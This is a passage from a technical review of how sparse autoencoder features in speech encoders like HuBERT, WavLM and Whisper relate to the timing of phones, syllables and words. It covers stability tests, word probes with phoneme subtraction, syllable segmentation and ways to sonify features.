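A low score means that the neuron is active mainly for a few classes. To test whether such neurons matter, Kawamura and colleagues set 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech to zero. A classifier then recognised those two emotions less well, while zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. The shared neurons clearly contribute to the decision, but we can't tell from the clip labels whether they respond to, for example, a 200-millisecond shout or the loudness of the whole clip.

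Averaging over time causes a similar loss. In their work on Whisper's invented transcripts, Aparin, Popov and colleagues averaged each feature only over the frames where it was active. A feature that is active at 2.0 for a single frame then has the same average as one that stays at 2.0 for ten seconds.

Research on neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound into a short code and rebuild it, moved from clips to frames within a few months. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied accents. They averaged all the frames of a recording before the SAE because an accent is spread over the whole utterance, so each entry had one value per recording instead of a trace over time.

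They found that codecs differ in where the accent information is. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, which learned partly from HuBERT or WavLM, it was mainly in which entries were active. In codecs that follow the sound more directly, it was more in how strongly the entries were active. Applying a threshold to a trace discards that strength, so for such codecs a researcher may learn more by correlating the full trace with a property of the sound.

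In a follow-up on age, gender and accent, Wang, Feng and colleagues trained the SAEs on single frames and counted the frames in which each entry was active. They picked out entries that were active more often for one group of speakers than for another, changed those entries and rebuilt the sound. Classifiers then tended to rate the speaker as closer to the other group. Changing random entries in Mimi had a smaller effect. AudioSAE reports phone accuracy without this kind of control.

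Wang, Feng and colleagues average the frame counts per recording without dividing by its length, so if older speakers had longer recordings, every dictionary entry would have a higher count for them. The labels also describe speakers rather than intervals. These SAEs produce activation traces, but matching them to intervals would require phone or word times, and at least one of the five codecs, at about 12 frames per second, is too slow to resolve most single phones.

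### The same feature in a second dictionary

The number 3249 means nothing outside one particular SAE. A second SAE, trained on the same vectors from a different random start, will have its features in a different order and may not have the same ones. To find out how many recur, Aparin and colleagues compared the frames in which two features were active. They used the overlap score again, this time between two features:

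overlap = frames where both are active / frames where at least one is active

A feature counted as stable if its overlap with at least one feature in the other SAE was above 0.5. The table gives the share of HuBERT's 6,144 features that were stable.

| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (LibriSpeech) | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
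| Sound events (FSD50K) | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music (MTG-Jamendo) | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Aparin and colleagues report in their summary that over 50 per cent of features are stable. For speech, this is true of layers 10 and 12 but not of the three earlier layers in the table, and in layer 1 more than nine features in ten have no counterpart in a second dictionary. Tanibata and colleagues' probes decode pitch best from layer 1, so a researcher who finds a pitch feature there should check whether it also appears in a second dictionary before describing its timing.

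The test is strict for features with short runs. If two features each have runs of m frames and one always starts a frame later, their overlap is (m − 1) / (m + 1). For three-frame runs this is exactly 0.5, which fails. For ten-frame runs it is 0.82. Some of the unstable features may therefore respond to the same sounds in both dictionaries, with slightly different edges. Also comparing the features' directions in the encoder's vector space would separate these cases from features that are really missing from one dictionary.

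By this measure, at most 180 of HuBERT's features, or 3 per cent, have a counterpart in the same layer of Whisper. The 12.5-millisecond difference between the models' frame centres explains little of the mismatch. It gives an event a different frame number in the two models 62.5 per cent of the time, but two otherwise identical features with two-frame runs would still overlap by about 0.52. Aparin and colleagues think the likely reason is that the models were trained on different data and tasks.

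### Features that disappear in noise

All the scores so far assume that a feature responds the same way each time a sound occurs. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues tested this in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* by corrupting the sound given to seven frozen audio encoders. In a small version of Whisper, the vectors kept nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped activating. This Whisper model also had the largest drop in classification score of the seven encoders.

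A small change in the vector can have this effect because of the cut-off. If a feature is just above the cut-off in clean speech, a slight fall sets its trace to zero while the phone is still present. With Top-k, noise can also displace the feature by raising other entries above it.

The encoders also differed in how many features carried the evidence for a label. CLAP-HTSAT, which was trained to match sounds with written descriptions, concentrated it in about eight SAE features on average, while the speech encoders spread it over larger and less specific sets. In a speech encoder, the match between one feature and one kind of interval is therefore likely to be incomplete, and a group of features may follow a phone better than any single feature.

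Batra and colleagues also trained networks to predict each layer's vectors from sparse features of the layer before. The best predictions explained 99.8 per cent of the variance, but the correlation between explained variance and how specific the features were to one class was only 0.123 across all the layers they compared. As with Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, low error is a poor guide to whether features have clear meanings.

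To see whether noise changes a feature's timing, a researcher can add noise to TIMIT recordings and repeat the procedure. The hand-marked times remain valid because adding noise doesn't move the phones. Running an aligner on the noisy recordings would introduce new label errors. If recall falls while the onset lag stays the same, the feature misses some phones but is still well timed on the rest. If the onset lag grows, noise has probably pushed the weak early part of each run below the threshold, so the delay comes from the threshold rather than the encoder.

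## Features that last a word and features that last a frame

The onset lag measures when a feature switches on, but not how long it stays on. A feature that is active for only one frame in every "she" can't be marking the word for its full length, though it might mark the start of the word or the start of the "sh" sound.

### Measuring how long a feature lasts

The simplest measure is the length of an active run, counted as 20 milliseconds per frame. Length alone doesn't show what kind of unit the feature follows, because some phones are longer than some words. In the TIMIT sentence, the "sh" of "she" lasts 148 milliseconds and the whole word "your" lasts 130. Recall and precision, applied to a single run, compare it with a labelled phone, syllable or word. Recall is then the run's coverage of the unit, and 1 − precision is its spill, the share of the run that lies outside the unit. A further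 measure is where in the unit the feature peaks:

peak position = (time of the highest activation − start of the unit) / length of the unit

In HuBERT, frames 23 to 34 have their centres inside "she", and the first eight are in the "sh". Three invented features illustrate the measures.

| Active frames | Run length | Coverage of "sh" | Spill beyond "sh" | Coverage of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
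| 23–34 | 240 ms | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 23–30 | 160 ms | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 23 only | 20 ms | 13% | 0% | 8% |

The word-long feature matches "sh" perfectly on coverage alone, so a researcher has to report spill as well. The peak position is 0 at the start of a unit and 1 at its end. A word feature would tend to peak late in a system that processes sound only from left to right, after enough of the word has passed. HuBERT's transformer layers have access to the whole utterance, so a word feature there could be at full strength from the word's first frame.

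With many occurrences of the same phone or word, a researcher can fit a straight line:

run length = a + b × length of the unit

If b is close to 1, the run grows and shrinks with the unit, and if b is close to 0, the run has a fixed length in milliseconds. The constant a is the extra time the feature stays on around the unit's edges.

Run length also differs from the integration window, which is the amount of sound that affects a feature. The HuBERT feature that seems to mark the start of speech may need half a second of sound to distinguish speech from a cough, yet be active for only a few frames. A feature for steady noise may need 25 milliseconds of sound and stay active for minutes.

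### Slowing the speech down

Long and short occurrences of a word usually differ in stress and clarity too, so natural speech is an imperfect test of what sets a run's length. Stretching a recording lengthens the words without otherwise changing them. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* describes this test in ferrets, using speech and ferret calls stretched and compressed by a factor of two without changing the pitch. The ferrets' integration windows kept the same length in milliseconds, so they depended on absolute time. Keshishian and colleagues found that only the early layers of DeepSpeech2 behave this way, while the later layers follow the structure of the speech.

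Both studies measured how much sound a response depends on. To test how long a feature stays active, a researcher would stretch the recording, run the encoder again and compare run lengths. There seems to be no such test of single features in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM or Whisper, but the tools for one exist. *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (2022) uses a phase vocoder, a standard method for changing speed without changing pitch, to check whether clusters of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM frames are robust to changes such as a 20 per cent speed-up.

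That is a small change on a 20-millisecond grid. It shortens "she" by two frames and a 65-millisecond phone by about half a frame. The effect of slowing speech to half speed is easier to measure, because "she" then lasts 486 milliseconds, or about 24 frames. Doubling the hand-marked times gives the new ones, so no new alignment is needed.

Fitting the line above to measurements at several speeds is best, because a simple ratio can mislead. Suppose a feature is active throughout "she" and for 60 milliseconds on either side. Its run lasts 363 milliseconds at normal speed and 606 at half speed. The ratio is 1.67, which falls between the 1 expected if the run had a fixed duration and the 2 expected if it scaled with the word. The fitted line has b = 1 and a = 120 milliseconds, so the run lasts as long as the word plus a fixed margin.

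Stretched speech also differs from real slow speech, because a phase vocoder lengthens the burst of a "t" as much as the vowel after it. If a run breaks up at half speed, the cause may be that the model processes the unfamiliar sound poorly. This explanation is less likely if a check beforehand shows that a phone probe still works on the stretched recordings.

### A word label on every frame

*Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, by Huo and Dunbar, gives the most direct evidence for information that lasts a whole word. They used the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and a LibriSpeech development set with about five hours of speech. They used forced alignments to give every frame a phoneme label, from 42 categories including three for non-speech, and a word label, from 8,217 words plus silence. They then trained a linear probe to predict the word from a single frame, without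 pooling.

In the last convolutional layer, the probe identified almost no words. Accuracy rose sharply in the transformer layers and peaked at a little over 90 per cent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. In those layers, a linear probe given 20 milliseconds from the middle of "greasy" can usually pick the word out of more than 8,000.

The figure may be too high for new recordings. Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they kept all the frames of an utterance in the same fold. In five hours of speech with 8,217 different words, many words must occur only once. A probe can't identify a word that is missing from its training data, so a score above 90 per cent would be hard to reach if whole utterances were held out. If the data were split by frame, the probe could be trained on frame 60 of one "greasy" and tested on frame 61 of the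 same one. It might then be recognising that particular stretch of audio, because neighbouring frames share most of their context. Holding out whole utterances, and scoring only words that also occur in the training data, would show whether the figure holds for new recordings.

### Subtracting the phones

Even a score of 90 per cent on a fair test wouldn't show that the model represents words as such, because a frame that encodes enough of a word's phonemes also identifies the word. Huo and Dunbar therefore removed the phoneme information and retrained the word probe on what was left.

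They first rescaled every number in the vectors to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then they fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a small penalty on large weights, which predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme label alone. The best such prediction is roughly the average vector of all frames with that label. Subtracting it leaves the residual:

residual = frame's vector − predicted vector for its phoneme

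Here is the step for a single number in the vector, with invented values:

| Frame | Value | Average for the phoneme | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sh" in "she" | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| "sh" in "wash" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Vowel in "she" | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Last vowel in "greasy" | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Before the subtraction, values up to 2 indicate "sh" and values from 3 upwards indicate the vowel. Afterwards, the phonemes have the same average, so the number no longer separates them. It still separates the words, because "she" has +1 in both of its phones.

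Huo and Dunbar repeated this with diphones (a phoneme and its left or right neighbour) and triphones (a phoneme and both neighbours). When they fitted the regression, they left out frames whose label contained the whole word, because subtracting the diphone "sh" plus vowel would otherwise also subtract the word "she".

Huo and Dunbar used a phoneme probe as a check. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 28 per cent in layer 9 of HuBERT and from 84 to 27 per cent in layer 7 of wav2vec 2.0. Always guessing the most common phoneme would score 11.6 per cent, so some phoneme information remained. Most of it remained because they had left out one-phoneme words. When they included these words, the accuracy fell below 16 per cent in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

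Subtraction can also make the phoneme label easier to decode, because the amount subtracted depends on the label and can leave a trace of it in the residual. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, the phoneme probe scored 78 per cent after the subtraction, up from 46. Without the rescaling, scores rose in many more layers. Anyone who uses the method on SAE features should compare probe scores before and after subtraction at the layer in question.

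Removing phonemes left the pattern of word accuracy across layers unchanged, and removing diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the early layers. Removing triphones lowered it substantially in most layers. Results in the four best layers were mixed, with a large drop for words of three to six phonemes. Accuracy there was still well above the 50.3 per cent achievable by always guessing the most common word for a given triphone.

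### A word token or a wide phonetic context

Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models combine information from the surrounding sound into something like a "token" that identifies the word at any frame within it. They find this notable because the training task doesn't require it. HuBERT is trained to fill in gaps of at least 200 milliseconds, about three average phonemes, and its targets come from clustering single frames.

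A triphone is only three phonemes long, so subtracting it could leave information about more distant phonemes. HuBERT's frames change measurably with sound up to two seconds away, and a frame that encoded five or six phonemes would identify most words without representing any word as a unit. Huo and Dunbar accept this explanation as plausible. They stopped at triphones because most longer sequences are too rare for a reliable regression.

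The two explanations predict different behaviour over time. A word token should stay the same through the word and change once, at the boundary, while a window of phonetic context should change a little at every phone, including those inside words. A researcher could take pairs of frames 60 milliseconds apart, subtract the phone information, and compare pairs inside one word with pairs that span two words. If the frames are equally similar in both kinds of pair, there is no token. Another test is to compare examples like "car go" and "cargo", which have nearly the same phones but different words.

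Even 100 per cent probe accuracy can't show whether a single feature lasts for the whole word. A linear probe has one set of weights for "greasy", but those weights can be the sum of a pattern found at the beginning of the word and another found at the end. The probe then outputs "greasy" at every frame, although nothing in the vector stays constant.

Huo and Dunbar also tried the residuals on word discovery, in which a program divides speech into words and groups them without a transcript. The program puts a boundary wherever neighbouring frames of HuBERT's layer 9 differ most, then clusters the segments. One score is the normalised edit distance, the share of phonemes that must change to turn one member of a cluster into another.

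| Removed from layer 9 | Edit distance within clusters (lower is better) | Words with both edges right, F1 | Boundary R-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 | 0.162 | 0.513 |
| Phonemes | 0.463 | 0.169 | 0.513 |
| Triphones | 0.556 | 0.136 | 0.474 |

Removing phonemes made the clusters purer but hardly moved the boundaries. Removing triphones made everything worse. Huo and Dunbar attribute this to the program losing a clue, since some phoneme sequences are typical of word edges. The test also needs aligned phonemes, which a real word-discovery program wouldn't have.

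### Where in the word the information is strongest

Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, found that it matters which frame of a word a researcher picks, so the frames don't all carry the same token. They took about 7,000 occurrences of 500 words and represented each by one frame, by the average of one quarter of the word, or by the average of the whole word. They then measured how well each version matched the word's identity, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a vector's numbers that correlate best with a set of labels. In all ten models they studied, the central frame and the second and third quarters did as well as the whole-word average. Frames near the edges did less well.

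Label errors explain part of this. The word times came from the Montreal Forced Aligner, whose word starts are off by about one frame on average, so the first frame of a word will often belong to its neighbour. An error of one frame can't explain much of a weakness that spans a quarter of a long word.

Another test was to decide whether two stretches of speech, each half a second to two seconds long, were the same word. Comparing the averages of their frames gave a stronger bias towards the start. For wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, averaging only the second quarter worked better than averaging the whole word. One reason may be that many long English words share endings such as "-ing". *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) reports that for WavLM, averaging the whole word worked better than averaging any one quarter.

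In the same comparison, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM contained about equally good word information by canonical correlation, but by averaging, wav2vec 2.0 was the worst of the base models and WavLM the best. Pasad and colleagues then replaced the averages with dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences frame by frame and lets either one stretch to fit. Every model they tried improved, wav2vec 2.0 the most and WavLM the least, so the gap narrowed. With a small recurrent network trained on the frames, the two were nearly equal, with an average precision of 0.93 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.95 for WavLM.

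The words "cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes in opposite orders. If each frame held only its own phone, averaging the frames of each word would give nearly the same result for both, while frame-by-frame matching would tell them apart by comparing "k" with "t". If all the frames in a word instead shared a constant token, averaging would help, because it keeps what the frames share and blurs the rest. WavLM's results are closer to this second case and wav2vec 2.0's to the first, so a word-long feature seems more likely to be found in WavLM.

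Another possible reason is that cosine similarity between averaged vectors weights each direction in proportion to its size, so strong but irrelevant directions can hide a weak token. Canonical correlation can still find it. wav2vec 2.0 may therefore have both a faint constant signal and a strong sequence of phones.

Word boundary detection gives some support to the idea that the constant part is faint. If the constant part dominated the vector, neighbouring frames would differ little inside a word and a lot at its edges. Pasad and colleagues placed boundaries where neighbouring frames differed most and compared them with Buckeye's hand-corrected word times, with a tolerance of 20 milliseconds. The F1 was 0.39 for HuBERT and 0.34 for wav2vec 2.0. The R-value for wav2vec 2.0 was only 0.09, which suggests many false boundaries within words.

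### Pulling a word's frames together

Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, searched for the constant part directly. They trained a linear map z = Wx on the frames of wav2vec 2.0, using 100 hours of speech with word times. For a frame z in one occurrence of a word, z₊ is any frame from another occurrence of the same word, and z₋ is any frame from a different word. With d for cosine distance and m for a fixed margin, the loss is:

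loss = max(0, m + d(z, z₊) − d(z, z₋))

The loss does not depend on a frame's position within the word. The first frame of one "shirts" has to end up close to the last frame of another, and every frame of "shirts" has to end up far from the frames of "shirt". Training therefore favors directions in which a word's frames have similar values from start to finish.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the result with analogies. They took the averaged vector for "shirts", subtracted "shirt", added "cheese" and looked for "cheeses" among 334,008 spoken words. Both the original and the mapped vectors did far better than chance, with layer 8 best. Grammar affected the mapped vectors much less. Using a plural noun to predict a verb form, or the reverse, lowered the target's rank by about 7 places on average, against 35 for the original vectors. The mapped vectors still preserved the sound rule that the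 ending is "z" after a voiced sound and "s" after a voiceless one. So if this map has found a word token, the token seems to reflect the word's form more than its grammar.

The map was trained to make a word's frames alike, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that this may erase information about timing. They therefore repeated the analogies with single phonemes, subtracting the "t" of "shirts" from its final "s" and adding the difference to the end of "cheese". If all the frames of "shirts" had become identical, the difference would have been zero and the method would have returned "cheese". The analogies worked anyway, so the vectors still change within the word.

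### Syllables as a middle scale

English speakers produce about four to six syllables per second, so a syllable lasts around 200 milliseconds, which is longer than a typical phone and shorter than a long word. Several groups have used HuBERT and WavLM to cut speech into syllables without labels, mainly to get shorter sequences for language models.

Plain HuBERT's features show syllables poorly. *SD-HuBERT* (2023) fine-tunes the model on speech alone with a sentence-level task, after which syllables appear as blocks of similar frames. *Sylber* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from that fine-tuned model, finds its syllables, averages the frames in each one, and trains the network to output that average at every frame of the syllable. The resulting features are nearly constant within a syllable and change abruptly at its edges. They give 4.27 units per second, or one every 234 milliseconds,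 which is just under twelve frames.

*SyllableLM* (2024) gets its initial syllable boundaries from HuBERT's training loss. It slides a mask across the recording and measures how well HuBERT predicts the hidden part, because hiding a whole syllable affects the loss differently from hiding part of one. It then trains a second network on targets that stay constant within each segment, much as Sylber does.

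*ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026) finds boundaries without training a new encoder. It computes the length (the square root of the sum of squares) of each frame's vector in layer 13 of the large WavLM, smooths these lengths over three frames, and marks a boundary at each clear peak.

| System | Extra training | F1, Cho and colleagues' test | R-value | F1, Visser and colleagues' test | R-value |
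|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | None | 39 | 50 | – | – |
| SD-HuBERT | Whole sentences | 68 | 71 | – | – |
| Sylber | Flat syllable targets | 72 | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| SyllableLM, 5 units per second | Flat syllable targets | – | – | 75 | 77 |
| ZeroSyl | None | – | – | 72 | 75 |

These scores count a boundary as correct if it falls within 50 milliseconds of a true one. With a true boundary every 200 to 250 milliseconds, the allowed zones cover 40 to 50 per cent of the recording, so HuBERT's precision of 51 per cent is close to chance. Visser and colleagues also shifted each system's boundaries by a constant, tuned on other recordings, to cancel any delay in its vectors. That is fair for comparing systems, but it removes the lag that someone studying timing would want to measure.

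ZeroSyl is the most informative of these systems about how long features last, because it uses WavLM unmodified. Sylber's flat runs come from its training targets, so they are weak evidence about HuBERT. SyllableLM's units also depend on a chosen rate. At 8.33 units per second instead of 5, the system finds 91 per cent of the syllable boundaries, but half of the boundaries it marks are false.

ZeroSyl's signal could also affect activation traces. An SAE multiplies the vector by fixed weights, so lengthening the vector raises the activation of any feature that points roughly the same way. If WavLM's vectors grow at syllable boundaries, a feature near its threshold could switch on there and off again in mid-syllable without any change in what the vector represents. One test is to scale every vector to the same length before applying a probe direction and check whether the runs stay the same.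 Visser and colleagues leave open why the vectors lengthen at syllable boundaries.

### Run lengths of single dictionary entries

Nobody seems to have published a distribution of run lengths for SAE features in speech. The closest work, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), learns a separate time scale for each feature of a text language model, but measures it in tokens, which have no fixed duration. In audio, the SAEs of Wang and colleagues and of Aparin and colleagues would suit the measurement because their training doesn't favour long runs.

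The measurement needs only a trained SAE and TIMIT or Buckeye:

  1. Fix one threshold per feature, for example half of its 99th-percentile activation over the frames where it is active.
  2. List all its runs, once as they are and once with one-frame gaps merged.
  3. Report the median run length, and the share of active frames that belong to runs of each length.
  4. Add coverage, spill and peak position for phones, syllables and words, and the slope b for each.

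The share of active frames matters because short runs can outnumber the long runs that contain most of a feature's active frames. If a feature has nine runs of one frame and one run of 30, its median run is one frame, but 77 per cent of its active frames are in the long run.

Comparing a feature's average run length with chance is a weak test of persistence. A feature active at random in 0.8 per cent of frames would have an average run of 1.008 frames, so almost any real feature will look persistent. Speech changes slowly compared with a frame, so even a feature of the raw spectrum would stay on through most of an "sh". Training an SAE of the same size on the last convolutional layer gives a better baseline. If features in layer 9 have longer runs than features in the convolutional layer, the transformer layers have added the extra persistence.

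Correlating the trace with a copy of itself shifted by k frames gives a check on run length that needs no threshold. If a feature's runs all last m frames and are far apart, the correlation falls almost linearly from 1 at k = 0 to about 0 at k = m.

### One long run or several short ones

Suppose WavLM did hold a constant signal for "she" through all twelve frames, added to a signal for the current phone. An SAE could represent these frames in two ways. It could use one entry for "she" throughout, plus an entry for "sh" and then one for the vowel. Or it could use an entry for "the 'sh' of 'she'", then another for "the vowel of 'she'".

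| | During "sh" | During the vowel | Active entries per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | "she" and "sh" | "she" and the vowel | 2 |
| Combined entries | "sh" of "she" | vowel of "she" | 1 |

Both reconstruct the vectors perfectly. The combined version is sparser, so it can have a lower training loss, at least for common words. A researcher looking at run lengths would then find two short features and no word-long one, even though the encoder's signal lasted the whole word.

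The SAEs of Aparin and colleagues are too small for either version. They have 6,144 entries, fewer than the 8,217 words in Huo and Dunbar's five hours of speech, so they can't have one entry per word, let alone one for each phone of each word. Most words would have to share entries, for instance one for words that begin with "gr" and another for words that end in "zy". "Greasy" would then be a combination of entries, each with its own run.

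A word probe can reveal such a relay. If w is the probe's direction for a word, dⱼ the direction of entry j and fⱼ(t) its activation at frame t, the entry adds this much to the word's score:

contribution of entry j at frame t = fⱼ(t) × (w · dⱼ)

If a single feature lasts the whole word, one dictionary entry supplies most of the probe's score from start to finish. If several entries form a relay, the largest contribution passes from one entry to the next while the total stays level. If the total rises and falls with each phone, the probe has probably been combining phonetic context. The probe should also work on whole held-out utterances, and the result should hold in a second dictionary.

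## Listening to what a feature responds to

The measurements so far compare a feature with existing labels. If a feature responds to something the labels leave out, such as a creaky voice or a microphone switching on, a researcher may have to identify it by listening. Sonification means making audible what a feature responds to. The listener may hear a recording, a recording cut up and rearranged, or a computer-generated sound. The less the sound resembles a recording, the more of it comes from the method rather than the feature.

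| Method | Starting point | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest clips | Recordings ranked by peak activation | Real speech | The listener names a neighbouring sound |
| Averaged spectrogram | One second of sound around each active frame | A picture | Averaging blurs anything that isn't at a fixed distance from the frame |
| Joined frames | Active frames cut out of their recordings | A patchwork of fragments, or a caption for it | The cuts remove cues |
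| Optimisation | Random noise | Artificial sound that excites the feature | The sound resembles nothing a person could name |
| Decoding | The network's internal vectors | Reconstructed sound | The decoder adds detail of its own |

### The strongest clips, with the peak made louder

EllenaR ran 10,000 two-second clips through the smallest Whisper model, selected the clips where a neuron reached its highest values, and turned up the volume around the frame where it peaked. A two-second clip contains about 24 phones at TIMIT's average of one every 82 milliseconds, so without the louder stretch a listener would hardly know which phone to listen for.

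EllenaR could label 40 of the first 50 neurons in the third of the encoder's four layers. Most of the labels are single sounds or small groups of similar ones, such as "m", "p" and "b/d". Two neurons responded to noise and one to a microphone turning on. A few labels describe sounds longer than a single phone, such as "the", "st" and "air".

The label "the" is harder to trust than "m". Two other neurons in the list have the label "th", and "the" is by far the most common English word with that consonant. A neuron that responds only to the consonant would therefore also have many clips of "the" among its strongest. Testing the neuron on clips of "this", "other" and "breathe" would settle whether it responds to the word or only to the consonant.

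A neuron can also respond to sounds that its strongest clips don't contain. When EllenaR played only the top clips for one neuron, it seemed to respond to a single phoneme, but clips at other activation levels showed that it responded to "sh", "ch" and "j". Another neuron responded to both "c" and "g". EllenaR also warns that the choice of dataset may bias the labels. If none of the 10,000 clips contained whispering, a neuron for whispering would still have ten strongest clips, and a listener would label it with whatever those clips had in common.

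### One phone at five clip lengths

Suppose a HuBERT feature is active throughout the "sh" of "she" in the TIMIT sentence and nowhere else. It peaks at frame 26, which is centred at 0.5325 seconds. A researcher cuts a clip around that moment and asks someone to describe it. The descriptions in the table are guesses, but the clips' contents follow from TIMIT's labels.

| Clip length | Sound in the clip | Share that is "sh" | Likely description |
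|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | The middle of the hiss | 100% | "A click" or "noise" |
| 100 ms | Most of the hiss | 100% | "S" or "sh" |
| 300 ms | 85 ms of silence, the "sh", and 67 ms of the vowel | 49% | "She" |
| 1 s | "She had" and the beginning of "your" | 15% | "She had", or "a woman talking" |
| 2 s, from the start of the recording | About half the sentence | 7% | The words, or "someone reading aloud" |

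The feature is the same in every row. A researcher might conclude from the 300-millisecond clip that it responds to a word, and from the two-second clip that it responds to female voices or to read speech.

Comparing several clips helps only if they are short. A two-second clip contains about 24 phones, so a common phone that makes up 8 per cent of all phones has a 1 − 0.92²⁴, or 86 per cent, chance of occurring in it at least once. The chance that this phone occurs in all ten of a feature's strongest clips by luck is then 23 per cent. With 300-millisecond clips, which contain about four phones each, that chance falls to about three in a million.

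People also need context, so a clip can be too short for them to identify. A feature may follow an ordinary phone even if listeners can't name a 20-millisecond fragment of it. It helps to play clips of several lengths, starting with the shortest so that the longer ones don't give the answer away, and to note the shortest length at which listeners agree. In the example, they would probably agree on "sh" at 100 to 150 milliseconds. When they hear "she" at 300 milliseconds, testing the feature on clips of "shoe" and "wash" will show whether the vowel matters.

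### Averaged spectrograms

Aparin and colleagues summarised many clips in one picture. They took the recordings in which a feature was most strongly active, cut a one-second spectrogram centred on an active frame from each, and averaged them cell by cell:

average(f, δ) = mean over the chosen frames t of log energy(f, t + δ)

Here f is a frequency band and δ is the time offset from the active frame, ranging from half a second before it to half a second after. A feature for the beginnings of words should have most of its energy to the right of the centre, and a feature for endings should have most of it to the left. The two HuBERT features for the edges of speech were found this way.

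Such a picture can also give a rough estimate of onset lag. If the energy begins 30 milliseconds to the left of the centre, the feature is active, on average, 30 milliseconds after the sound begins. But the estimate depends on which frames go into the average. If all five frames of a 100-millisecond run serve as centres, the same onset appears at five positions and spreads over 80 milliseconds. Using only the first frame of each run avoids this.

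Averaging works badly when a feature responds to two different sounds. If a feature responds to "c" half the time and "g" the other half, the average would resemble neither. Averaging also erases most of the context. The phone after next may begin 90 milliseconds away in one clip and 200 in another, so it is blurred in the average even if the feature depends on it.

### Joined frames and automatic captions

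Aparin and colleagues also summarized features without a human listener. They collected every frame in which a feature's activation was above 0.1, joined these frames end to end, and cut the result into two-second segments. A captioning model described each segment, and GPT-4o mini merged the descriptions into one label. This produced some labels that the datasets didn't have, including "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing".

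Automatic captioning worked much less well for speech. The caption for a feature that responded to "ba" was "a man is speaking". Aparin and colleagues mainly blame the captioning model, which was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds. They also point to the lack of context. They suggest that a feature for the vowel "A" would produce a string of different people uttering that vowel, which the model may label as a conversation. Most of their test recordings were also speech, so brief and weak activations on speech could bias any feature's label toward speech.

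Joining the fragments probably also distorts the sound. A two-second segment holds 100 frames of 20 milliseconds each. If the "ba" feature is active for three frames at a time, the segment consists of about 33 fragments, with a cut every 60 milliseconds. The sound wave jumps abruptly at each cut, which can add a click. Runs of a single frame would produce 50 cuts per second, enough to add a low buzz.

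The cuts also remove cues that identify a consonant. People recognise a "b" partly by the near-silence while the lips are closed and by how the resonances glide as the lips open into the vowel. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the "p" in "apply", whose cues include changes in the vowel before it, the burst, the noise after the burst and a partly voiceless "l". A 60-millisecond fragment may miss most of these, and joining fragments places each one next to sounds that didn't surround it in the original recording.

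Pitch survives much better because a man's vocal cords vibrate roughly 100 times a second, so even 20 milliseconds contain two full cycles. "A man is speaking" may therefore be a fair description of the remaining sound. To find out whether the captioning model or the joining was at fault, a researcher could play the same joined segments to people. The fault is in the model if they hear "ba, ba, ba", and in the joining if they also hear only a man's voice.

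Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, use whole clips to interpret SAE features in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They argue that a single audio position may be too short to contain a meaningful sound. To find a feature's most typical clips, they multiply its average activation over each clip by its coverage, here the share of the clip's positions where it is active. A captioning model describes the top four clips, and a language model names what the descriptions have in common. On a set of everyday sounds, the names matched the true labels with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.42 when they chose clips by average activation alone and 0.45 by coverage alone.

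This score suits features that respond to rain or an angry voice, which can last for a whole clip, but it doesn't suit features that respond to a phone. Suppose a feature is active at strength A for m of a clip's T positions. Its average activation is A × m / T and its coverage is m / T, so their product, the score, is A × m² / T². One "sh" in a two-second clip then scores 25 times as much as the same "sh" in a ten-second clip. For a phone feature, the "most typical" clips would tend to be the shortest ones in the collection.

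### Sounds made to excite a unit

A program can also generate a sound instead of searching for one. It starts from noise, uses gradients to find the small changes to the sound that would most raise the chosen unit's activation, makes them, and repeats. *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) does this for units in the transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0. The procedure amounts to increasing:

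score = activation of the unit at frame t − activation of its neighbours − loudness away from frame t

with some weight on each term. The starting noise is a set of random frequency components, each divided by its own frequency. At every step, the program shifts the sound slightly in time and adds a little noise, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of samples.

The sounds for early transformer layers were faintly speech-like and might represent phonemes or parts of phonemes. A second version maximised a unit's activation at every moment instead of at a single moment. It produced chaotic sounds with some repeating elements, some of them eerily human.

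The method has had clearer results in simpler networks. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) generated spectrograms for groups of five neurons in the second layer of a speech recogniser. For neurons that responded to the vowel of "cat", the spectrogram had strong bands at about 700 and 1,900 hertz, which are plausible resonances for that vowel. For "t", it switched quickly between loud and quiet several times across most frequencies. Nothing tied the pattern to a particular time, so it could appear more than once, and the spectrogram gives little information about when the neurons respond.

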